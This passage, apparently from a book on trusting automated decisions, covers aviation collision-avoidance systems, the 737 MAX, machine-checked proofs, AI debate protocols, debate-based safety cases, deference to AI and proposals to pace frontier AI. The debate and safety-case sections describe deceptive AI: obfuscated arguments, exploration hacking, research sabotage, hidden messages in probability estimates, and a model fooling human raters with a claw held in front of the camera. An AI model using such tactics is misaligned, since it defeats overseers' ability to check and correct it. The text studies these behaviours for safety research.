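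The crew has five seconds to start the maneuver. US guidance tells pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller has told them otherwise. They may disregard TCAS if following it would endanger the aircraft, or if they can clearly see the other aircraft and are sure of avoiding it. In both cases the pilots rely on information TCAS does not have.

Engineers built up the evidence for TCAS in stages. They first ran millions of computer simulations. In 1982, Piedmont Airlines carried a prototype on ordinary flights for about 900 hours with its displays hidden from the pilots, so engineers could study its advice before anyone acted on it. In 1987, Piedmont's pilots flew another 1,200 hours with the displays visible and were allowed to follow the advice.

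Safety studies cited by the FAA estimate that TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used on aircraft, reduces near-collisions by more than 90%. They also found that it causes a few. A pilot who hears "climb" cannot tell whether obeying will cause one, but is still much safer obeying every time than ignoring the system.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying toward the same point at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The Swiss controller in charge of both aircraft was working alone at two desks while his colleague rested, and his phone lines were out of order. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend.

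Seven seconds after the controller began telling the Tupolev to descend, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot in the Tupolev, who had no duties on that flight, pointed out the instruction to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and said the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 35 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people aboard.

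The controller's instruction might have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. But he did not know what TCAS had told either crew, and he missed the Boeing crew's report that they were descending. TCAS had told them to descend because the Tupolev was supposed to climb. When the Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead, the Boeing crew's instruction became dangerous. This is a strong reason to obey a system that coordinates several people, even for someone who trusts their own judgment.

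The rules had not made this clear. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned pilots against maneuvering in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction, but said that nothing in its procedures should prevent them from using their "best judgement". The Tupolev's manual prohibited such maneuvers, yet it described visual lookout and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision. In October 2002 the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller said, unless doing so was too dangerous. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly in 2003.

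Engineers also had to improve TCAS itself. The version on both aircraft could reverse an instruction when circumstances changed, but it worked badly when two aircraft close in height were both climbing or both descending because only one crew had obeyed. In a near-collision over Japan in 2001, pilots had also maneuvered against TCAS. The FAA says a new version, whose standards regulators and industry approved in 2008, reduces the risk of another accident like the one at Überlingen.

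### Calculating every instruction in advance

Even experts cannot explain everything TCAS does. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, says that engineers wrote its logic by hand over many years, and that the justification for some of its rules is no longer known to anyone. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, add that the logic is hard to modify.

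Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its instructions in a table that a computer calculates beforehand. Designers first describe how aircraft are likely to move, including how pilots may respond. They then assign a penalty to each bad outcome, very large for a collision and small for an unnecessary alarm. For every combination of heights, speeds and time remaining, the computer finds the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

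Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alarm carries a penalty of 10. In one situation, the chance of a collision is 1 in 500 if the system stays silent and 1 in 10,000 if it tells the pilot to climb. The expected penalty is then 20 points for silence and 11 for the instruction, so the table's entry is "climb". If the chance under silence were only 1 in 2,000, the expected penalty for silence would be 5 points and the system would stay silent.

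The real calculation must also account for what the system could do a second later, so it starts at the moment the aircraft would meet and works backward. Each instruction's total penalty is its immediate penalty plus the average penalty from what may follow, assuming the system chooses the best instruction at every later step. In flight, ACAS X estimates where the aircraft are and looks up the best instruction.

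People can inspect the costs and argue about them, which they could not do with TCAS's forgotten rules. But the only reason for a particular instruction in the table is that it had the lowest expected cost, which depends on the designers' description of the world. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, identify inaccurate sensors and differences between pilots as two reasons such systems are hard to build. An earlier design assumed that pilots respond to every alert. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that this assumption can make flying less safe when pilots behave differently, and they include uncertainty about pilots' responses in the calculation.

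Developers have tested ACAS X in billions of hours of simulated flight, according to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a computing center in Massachusetts. Simulations can still miss rare combinations of events, so *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) describes formal methods that calculate probabilities across a whole model of encounters instead of sampling them. The researchers chose their tasks with the ACAS X team to complement its own checks. Other researchers proved mathematically which instructions are safe under stated assumptions, and found cases where a development version of ACAS X gave different instructions. Both methods can find errors that simulations miss, but neither can establish whether real pilots will behave as the model assumes.

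### A fighter jet that takes over from its pilot

TCAS leaves the flying to the pilot, but the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls itself. It compares a jet's expected path with a map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS rolls it upright and pulls it up, then returns control to the pilot. Defence Blog reports that the system works even if the pilot is unconscious, and that a conscious pilot can override it.

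The Air Force had good reason to want a system that automatically pulls a fighter up before it hits the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. By the fall of 2010, testers had flown 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

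That is a small number of rescues, but each is unusually good evidence because investigators can calculate from flight data that the jet would have hit the ground seconds later. The grid company's board would have no such calculation after a disconnection.

Auto GCAS also waits until the last moment, when an attentive pilot would normally have pulled up already. This keeps false alarms rare and avoids interfering with pilots who fly low on purpose. The system can wait because a jet needs only a second or two to pull up. If a grid AI waited until it was certain of an attack, the attack might already have spread.

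### The Boeing 737 MAX

Earlier versions of the Boeing 737 had been flying for decades when the 737 MAX entered service in 2017. The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

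In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew fought it for several minutes before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019, another false reading triggered it on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide.

Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual and assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. A US congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Pilots could raise the nose with a switch, but MCAS could start pushing it down again five seconds after they let go. To stop it, they had to cut the power to the motor that moved part of the tail and then turn a wheel by hand.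 The Ethiopian crew cut the power but could not turn the wheel enough at high speed.

The 737's long record provided little evidence about MCAS, because earlier 737 airliners did not have it. Before the MAX could fly passengers again, Boeing had to make MCAS compare the readings from both sensors and push the nose down only once each time it rose too high.

### What makes a record worth trusting

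These systems differ in how well people tested them, how often the situation arises, what the system can do and how easily a pilot can overrule it:

| System | Main tests | How often the situation arises | What it can do | Pilot's power to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Simulations, then trials on airline flights | Often enough to monitor across about 25,000 installations | Tell the pilot to climb, descend or limit either | Full: the pilot flies the maneuver |
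| ACAS X | Billions of simulated hours and formal analysis | As for TCAS | Much the same on airliners | Full, as for TCAS |
| Auto GCAS | 1,670 automatic pull-ups | Rarely for any one pilot, but testers can stage it | Pull up once, then return control | The pilot can override it |
| MCAS, original version | Tests that relied on a wrong assumption about pilots | Rarely, but one bad sensor could trigger it on an ordinary flight | Push the nose down repeatedly | Hard to use in time |

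MCAS could take only one action, but it was still unsafe because it could repeat that action until the aircraft crashed. Being able to override a system does not guarantee safety either. The MAX crews needed an override that was easier to use, but the Tupolev's crew over Überlingen were free to disregard TCAS, and they died because they did. An override helps most when the person using it has information the system lacks, such as a clear view of the other aircraft.

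How a system was tested matters most. People came to trust TCAS and Auto GCAS through tests with real pilots or real aircraft in the situations the systems were built for. Boeing's tests did not adequately cover a false sensor reading combined with a confused crew, which occurred on both flights.

A record like these would be harder for the grid AI to earn. Mountains do not move, and other pilots also want to avoid a collision, but an attacker who learns how the AI detects attacks will try something else. Real attacks on this scale are also rare, so even a long record might contain few of them.

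The company could still copy Piedmont's first trial and run the AI for a year without connecting it to the switches. Engineers would record every disconnection it would have made, and investigators would check whether there had really been an attack. If the AI would have blacked out a region every month because of ordinary software faults, the company would find out without harming anyone. A year without false alarms would be much weaker evidence that the AI could recognize a real attack. The company would also need to repeat at least part of the trial for each new model, since it could differ from the old one as the MAX differed from earlier 737s.

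## The case for accepting what other machines have checked

A long record is weak evidence about a new kind of attack. The grid company could instead ask for evidence about the particular request. If other machines can check that the AI's conclusion is right, people may not need to follow how the AI reached it. They would only have to trust the checker, which can be far simpler than the AI.

### Proofs that nobody has read

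Suppose an AI reports that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 times 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying, without knowing how the AI found the factors. The pair of factors is a *proof certificate*, evidence that makes a claim easy to check even if the evidence was hard to find. The check does not depend on the AI's honesty, because wrong factors would not multiply to 8,051.

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, can check long proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. In Tau Ceti, a project described on Lean's website, people plan the work, AI systems write and review it, and the kernel checks the proofs.

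The Computational Complexity blog's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids, and put its results fully into Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean and that the community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Nobody could have read the whole proof by then, because at one line a second it would take more than six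 months without sleep.

People still had to read the formal statement being proved. The kernel checks that a proof establishes that statement, but it cannot check whether the statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis or something easier that resembles it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already provided a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, along with the theory of the zeta function. The statement is only a few lines long, and experts could examine it before anyone had a proof.

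### Why emergencies rarely come with an exact statement

The grid AI claims that cutting off the region will stop an attack and do less harm than waiting. To prove this in Lean, someone would have to define "attack" and "harm" exactly and describe the computers, the attackers and the hospitals in the same terms, which nobody has done. Any proof would also have to start from the log entries and meter readings. If an intruder had forged those, Lean's kernel would accept a valid proof of a false conclusion.

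Some parts of the decision are exact enough to check. The AI could supply a calculation showing that, in the company's model of the network, no remaining line would be overloaded once the region was disconnected. A small program might check the calculation within the 90 seconds.

The company could also prove facts about its controls beforehand, as Amazon Web Services does for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in a computer system. Its engineers write a model of the software in Lean and prove that the model is secure. They run the model and the real code on the same inputs and compare the results. With the same method, the grid company could prove that its controls never let the AI cut off two regions at once. Those controls would limit what the AI can do, but the engineer would still have to decide whether cutting off one region was right.

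A person may still be able to check parts of a claim that nobody can prove as a whole. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call this *verifiability without transparency*, meaning that the person tests the claim without seeing how the AI produced it. In their example, an AI tells a conference organizer that a schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, the check has at least a 1/J chance of finding it, however persuasive the AI is. The organizer accepts the schedule once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if one fails or time runs out.

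Such checks can take a long time. If one of 200 requirements is in conflict, 100 random checks have only about a 39% chance of finding it. Each further check also gives a tired person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Someone who does 95% of checks correctly will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method for questions that nobody can state exactly. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one system's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is right, each system does best by being honest, because its opponent would expose a lie.

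In the grid case, the first system might recommend cutting off the region and the second keeping it connected. The first points to a burst of commands to open switches in a neighboring region. The second replies that a maintenance program sends those commands every month. The first objects that the program was not due to run that night, and the second produces a schedule entry for that night, made in the afternoon under a technician's name. The first answers that the technician has been on leave since Monday, so someone else must have used the account. The second has no reply. The engineer can confirm the leave with one phone call, without reading any of the log entries.

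The phone call alone does not prove an attack. But the second system could have raised any objection, and if it debates well and is trying to win, its other objections were probably weaker. A debate can therefore be short, because it follows a single line through a huge tree of possible arguments, and a debater who abandons one line for another loses. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur working out which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game.

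The judge must be able to trust the evidence that the debate ultimately rests on. Irving and colleagues point out that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. An intruder who had also forged the leave records would fool the engineer, and perhaps both debaters.

Many diagnoses also rest on a lot of weak clues rather than one decisive fact. For these, the 2018 paper suggests that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it. People often find such arguments hard to judge, and experiments with judges have had mixed results.

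### How far debate reaches in theory

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. The judge in the analogy is a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

A judge who looks only at the question can settle the problems in a class called P. If one AI supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can settle the problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have certificates that are quick to check. If a second AI may then attack the evidence, the first wins when it has a statement x that survives every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀). "AI safety via debate" proves that if the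 number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfectly played debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

Suppose, for example, that the first system claims there are 78,498 primes below one million. It must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half to be split in the same way. After about 20 such steps, the two systems disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

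But the opponent has to know which half is wrong, and the theorem assumes that debaters can always work this out. Real systems have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In these *obfuscated arguments*, both sides may know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

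Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests can prove it is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to be sure which one to attack.

The trick also works in ordinary language. The dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong, and argues that it supports the answer. After doing this many times, the debater has probably made several false claims without knowing which ones are false.

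A misaligned grid AI could divide its case for a blackout into 1,000 steps, three of them false. The second system might be sure that there was no attack but unable to identify a false step, and checking one at random would have only a 0.3% chance of finding one. An honest argument for a real attack might also be long and depend on every step, so the judge could not tell the two arguments apart.

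Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can rely on debate only if an argument is small enough to search for flaws, or so robust that it fails only when many steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument. Experts can be justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to write out reasons a layperson could check step by step.

### Rules that penalize fragile arguments

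One remedy, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make the first system write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The second system then looks for a mistake, and if it reports one, a human judges only the disputed part. The honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The paper also formalizes one of its main theorems in Lean.

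The paper explains that a second system is needed because classical methods let a weak checker verify the work of one powerful prover only if the task has a mathematically precise definition. The main theorems behind those methods are false when the right answer depends on human judgments that nobody can write as a program. Competition between two provers makes up for this, but the first system has to spell out the entire argument. For the grid AI, that could mean justifying its reading of millions of log entries.

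Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid that problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The first system, the *prover*, splits its claim into subclaims. The second, the *estimator*, gives each subclaim a probability and does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover has hidden a flaw that even it cannot find, the estimator can give low probabilities to many subclaims, and the prover cannot show that any particular probability is unreasonable. An honest estimator wins on average, using computation comparable to the prover's.

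An honest prover wins only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not overturn the conclusion, so the protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments. The definition of stability in an early version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which the researchers have since corrected.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced this protocol with a simpler one for the same class of problems. Its example about research papers can be adapted to the grid. Suppose everyone agrees that the region is under attack if most of its 99 control computers contain malicious code, and the first system reports that 66 do. If the region is not under attack, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 reports are false, and picking one at random gives the second system about a one in four chance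 of exposing a lie. If the first system had reported only 50 infected computers, a single false report could reverse the conclusion, and a random pick might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Under the new rules, the second system wins by showing that an argument is too sensitive in this way.

The sensitivity, ρ, is about 4 for the report of 66 computers. A debate that goes through d levels of subclaims catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels and a ρ of 4, that is 1 in 64, so about 290 debates would give a 99% chance of catching a false answer. Each debate could end with a single question to a human. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking all the claims at the bottom level would take nearly a million questions.

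The new guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can handle arguments of this kind with substantially fewer questions.

Both protocols reject an argument when its soundness is unclear, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety. That is reasonable if the AI proposes publishing a result, since publication can wait. In the grid case, rejecting the argument means leaving the region connected, which could be the worse mistake.

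### Whether debate fits into 90 seconds

At an ordinary reading speed, the engineer could read about 360 words in 90 seconds, with no time left to phone anyone. Shortening a debate to fit that limit is risky. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simplified game in which each debater reveals one fact per round. If there are at least as many rounds as facts that matter to the answer, either debater can reveal them all, and the truth wins. With fewer rounds, the error can be very large.

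Debaters could also argue that there is too little time to settle the question. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. That would keep the debaters honest, but the engineer would still have to decide whether to accept the action.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) proposes debate mainly as a training method, so no debate has to fit into the time available for a decision. During training, two systems debate many questions, and the verdicts teach them to give answers they can defend. After that, according to the paper, "it suffices to stop" once the systems have given their answers. A system that takes actions needs one debate per action in training but none in use. Developers could train another model to predict human judges' verdicts, so people would not have to judge every training debate. The paper adds that a trained system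 could still simulate a debate before answering, to strengthen its answer.

The grid company could therefore hold its debates about simulated attacks in spring and let each debate take days. On the night of a real attack, the AI would answer in seconds. The engineer would be trusting a system that had learned from debates about other cases, and no one would have examined the reasons for this disconnection.

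In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to keep the debate running without people when the system is in use. The first system's answer stands unless the second points out a flaw. Two fast systems might finish within 90 seconds, giving the engineer a second opinion on this particular attack. But the second system's silence is good evidence only if it would have found and reported a flaw. If both systems are copies of one model, as Irving and colleagues suggest to keep them evenly matched, they may miss the same flaws.

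Training by debate can also fail. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves that honest debaters may have a winning strategy that competing systems never learn, even when cooperating systems could learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also add many mistakes. In some of the paper's examples, a learner that would make d mistakes with a perfect judge makes on the order of d × k if the judge is wrong k times. The company would therefore have good reason not to rush its judges in spring.

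Once the AI was in use, people could also judge full debates about a random sample of its past decisions. This works well if there are thousands of decisions and no single one matters much. But the AI might request a real regional blackout only once in ten years, so nearly all of the sample would be routine decisions or drills.

### A safety case that allows for mistakes

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The system works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. The argument makes four claims:

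1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. The share of errors stays small in use, because the company keeps training the system on debates about its new work.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim has a large gap. A model might avoid trying certain arguments during training so that training does not reinforce them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out.

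The fourth claim depends on sabotage requiring many bad actions. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each period, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being bad. If ruining a paper without detection took 20 bad actions, the company would be fairly safe. But if each action were a decision about whether to black out a region, the chance of at least one wrong decision in a period would be about 63%. A misaligned system might also save its errors for the decisions that matter most, so the sketch assumes that every error does as much harm as possible.

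When one act can do irreversible damage, the third claim fails too. Retraining after an error can improve the next decision, but it cannot undo the harm. The company would need to know beforehand that the system would also behave well outside training. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that both claims fail in such settings. They suggest that the system propose many candidate actions and debate them before taking one. The grid AI could debate whether to cut the data links, cut off part of the region or cut off all of it. They think this would help but not fully solve the problem, and they do not consider their overall argument strong with current techniques.

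Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in industrial safety, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most AI safety cases start when a developer has already built a system and wants to release it. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers build up the safety case from the first design until the equipment goes out of service. Aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout development, and passing the final tests is only part of the evidence. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to many other safety cases, since the sketch's main evidence concerns how developers train the system. But a grid company that bought a finished model would have no control over that training.

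### True answers with a hidden purpose

Even if debate always produced the right answer, a debater could still use it to pursue a second aim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different truthful arguments can win the same debate. The debater can choose one whose facts, framing and order serve that second aim.

In one version of doubly-efficient debate, the first system reports a probability at each step. The rules require these estimates to be accurate only within a margin, so the system can make each one slightly too high or too low without losing. A mathematical analysis shows that these small shifts can carry information about something the judge never asked about, and that the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

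In the grid case, a system might argue correctly that the region is under attack while choosing evidence that also points to a particular foreign government. The engineer would make the right decision about the region, but officials who read the transcript the next day might be more willing to retaliate. The researchers propose that the second system also look for small errors that persist over several rounds. This would limit such messages but give the judge more work, and it protects only against the strategy they studied.

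## Handing decisions over to AI, or slowing events down

In every answer so far, the 90 seconds are an exception, and the grid company's board has the rest of the year to study the AI, write its permissions and review its past decisions. But if developers release new models faster than anyone can study them, the board will fall behind in its spring review as well as on the night of an attack. Among people who expect human understanding to fall behind in general, some have proposed letting AI systems make most decisions, including decisions about AI, while others have proposed slowing events until people can keep up.

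### What it would mean to defer to AI

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considers handing decisions over to AI in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). He defines full deference as AI systems doing virtually all the work of developing their successors, handling outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and making the strategic decisions. He expects developers who avoid this to become less and less competitive. If they are in a great rush and cannot get more time, he thinks full deference is probably the best strategy left. He also says it "poses huge risks" and that having more time would be much better.

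At the grid company, deference would mean letting the AI cut off a region and also decide what it was allowed to cut off, when to install a newer model and how to test that model beforehand.

Greenblatt sets several conditions. The AIs must not be *scheming*, that is, pretending to share people's aims while working against them. His plan mostly assumes that developers have already solved this problem. The AIs must also be good at work people cannot check, such as judging whether a safety method will still work on a more capable model, and must try to do it well rather than just make it look convincing. Finally, they must remain open to correction by some group of people, who keep making the long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the world.

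He would hand decisions over to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability needed, and no more capable than top human experts. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. Waiting for smarter and faster ones would save little time. Suppose people need three months to prepare the handover, and the AIs then do work that would take humans a year. At 20 times human speed that work takes 18 days, and at 500 times it takes less than one. Either way, preparation accounts for most of the delay.

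Greenblatt hopes that the first AIs need only be good enough to start in a "Basin of Good Deference", where each generation makes the next better aligned and wiser. He is fairly confident that something like this exists, but he does not know how hard it is to reach. He guesses that AIs with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month over rivals, though he puts a question mark after the figure. He is also unsure how much extra work it would take to keep each generation trustworthy. It might take almost none, or ten times as much research as making the AIs more capable.

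The process depends on the AIs doing well at the task people are least able to check. Developers train a model partly by rewarding work that human judges approve of. If the judges cannot tell good safety research from bad, they will reward whatever convinces them, and the first generation of AIs will pass that fault on to the next. Greenblatt wants developers to test the AIs' behavior thoroughly and to find evidence that the results carry over to work nobody can check, though he accepts that the real task will differ enormously from the tests.

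Some supporters of handing decisions over to AI reply that each step can be small. Developers might start with an AI they trust to do three months of a top researcher's work. Copies of it would build and check a successor trusted with six months of work, which would in turn build one trusted with a year. Seven doublings would reach 32 years. People would only have to make sure that the first AI was not faking its good behavior, and each AI would then do the same for the next.

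Small errors could still add up. If each of the seven steps had a 5% chance of going wrong unnoticed, the whole chain would succeed only about 70% of the time. The AIs might catch one another's errors, but copies of one model may miss the same ones. Ten researchers with three months each also can't always judge what one researcher would conclude after six months, because some ideas only come after earlier ones have sunk in. The first step is the hardest. If developers catch the first AI scheming and train it to stop, they may only teach it to hide the scheming better.

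### AIs that supervise other AIs

A less drastic plan would hand supervision to AI but leave the goals to people. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, propose AI systems that make decisions for people on request but have no lasting aims beyond the tasks people give them. Such a delegate would not take even a helpful action outside its task and would never act against an explicit instruction. Users would keep rating its behavior after release, and developers would train later versions on the ratings.

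Tallinn and Ngo doubt that human ratings will be enough in the long run. In one experiment they describe, a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only looked as if the claw was grasping the ball. More capable systems could deceive their raters in ways that are much harder to spot, and could make decisions faster than people can review them. So other AIs would have to help. A *reward model*, for example, learns to imitate human ratings and can then rate billions of actions that no person will look at.

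The best objection to this comes from their own evidence. When people stopped supplying new ratings in the early experiments, the AIs eventually found bad behavior that the reward models still scored highly. People therefore have to keep judging new kinds of behavior, which are the kinds they understand least. The rule about instructions also has a gap, because a grid AI that never disobeyed the engineer could still black out the wrong region before the engineer had formed an opinion.

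### Proposals to slow AI development

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on the statement, argues that companies and governments must lay the groundwork early, because otherwise they will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods.

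In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace. He still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

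The speed limit, the most concrete part, would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic will start with 14. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It says the delay freed staff for security work, in which they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems. Earlier in November, the evaluation nonprofit METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

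Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait for each generation of AI absurdly short. He compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than slow down a little. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to become extremely capable. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These totals overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

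Other critics object to Amodei writing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the September essay, but the later proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

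On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and loosen the limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This directly answers the case for deference, because Greenblatt's conditions could all hold and people who understood nothing of what the AIs were doing might still have no real way to correct them.

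Under the plan, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that violated it. Pacing in general has the same weakness. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers it to a pause, which might leave everyone worse off, but says that nobody yet knows what it means in practice.

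### Longer decision windows

Slower AI development would give the company more months to study its AI, write permissions and run drills, but the engineer would still have only 90 seconds to decide. Proposals about nuclear weapons are meant to lengthen the time available for the decision itself.

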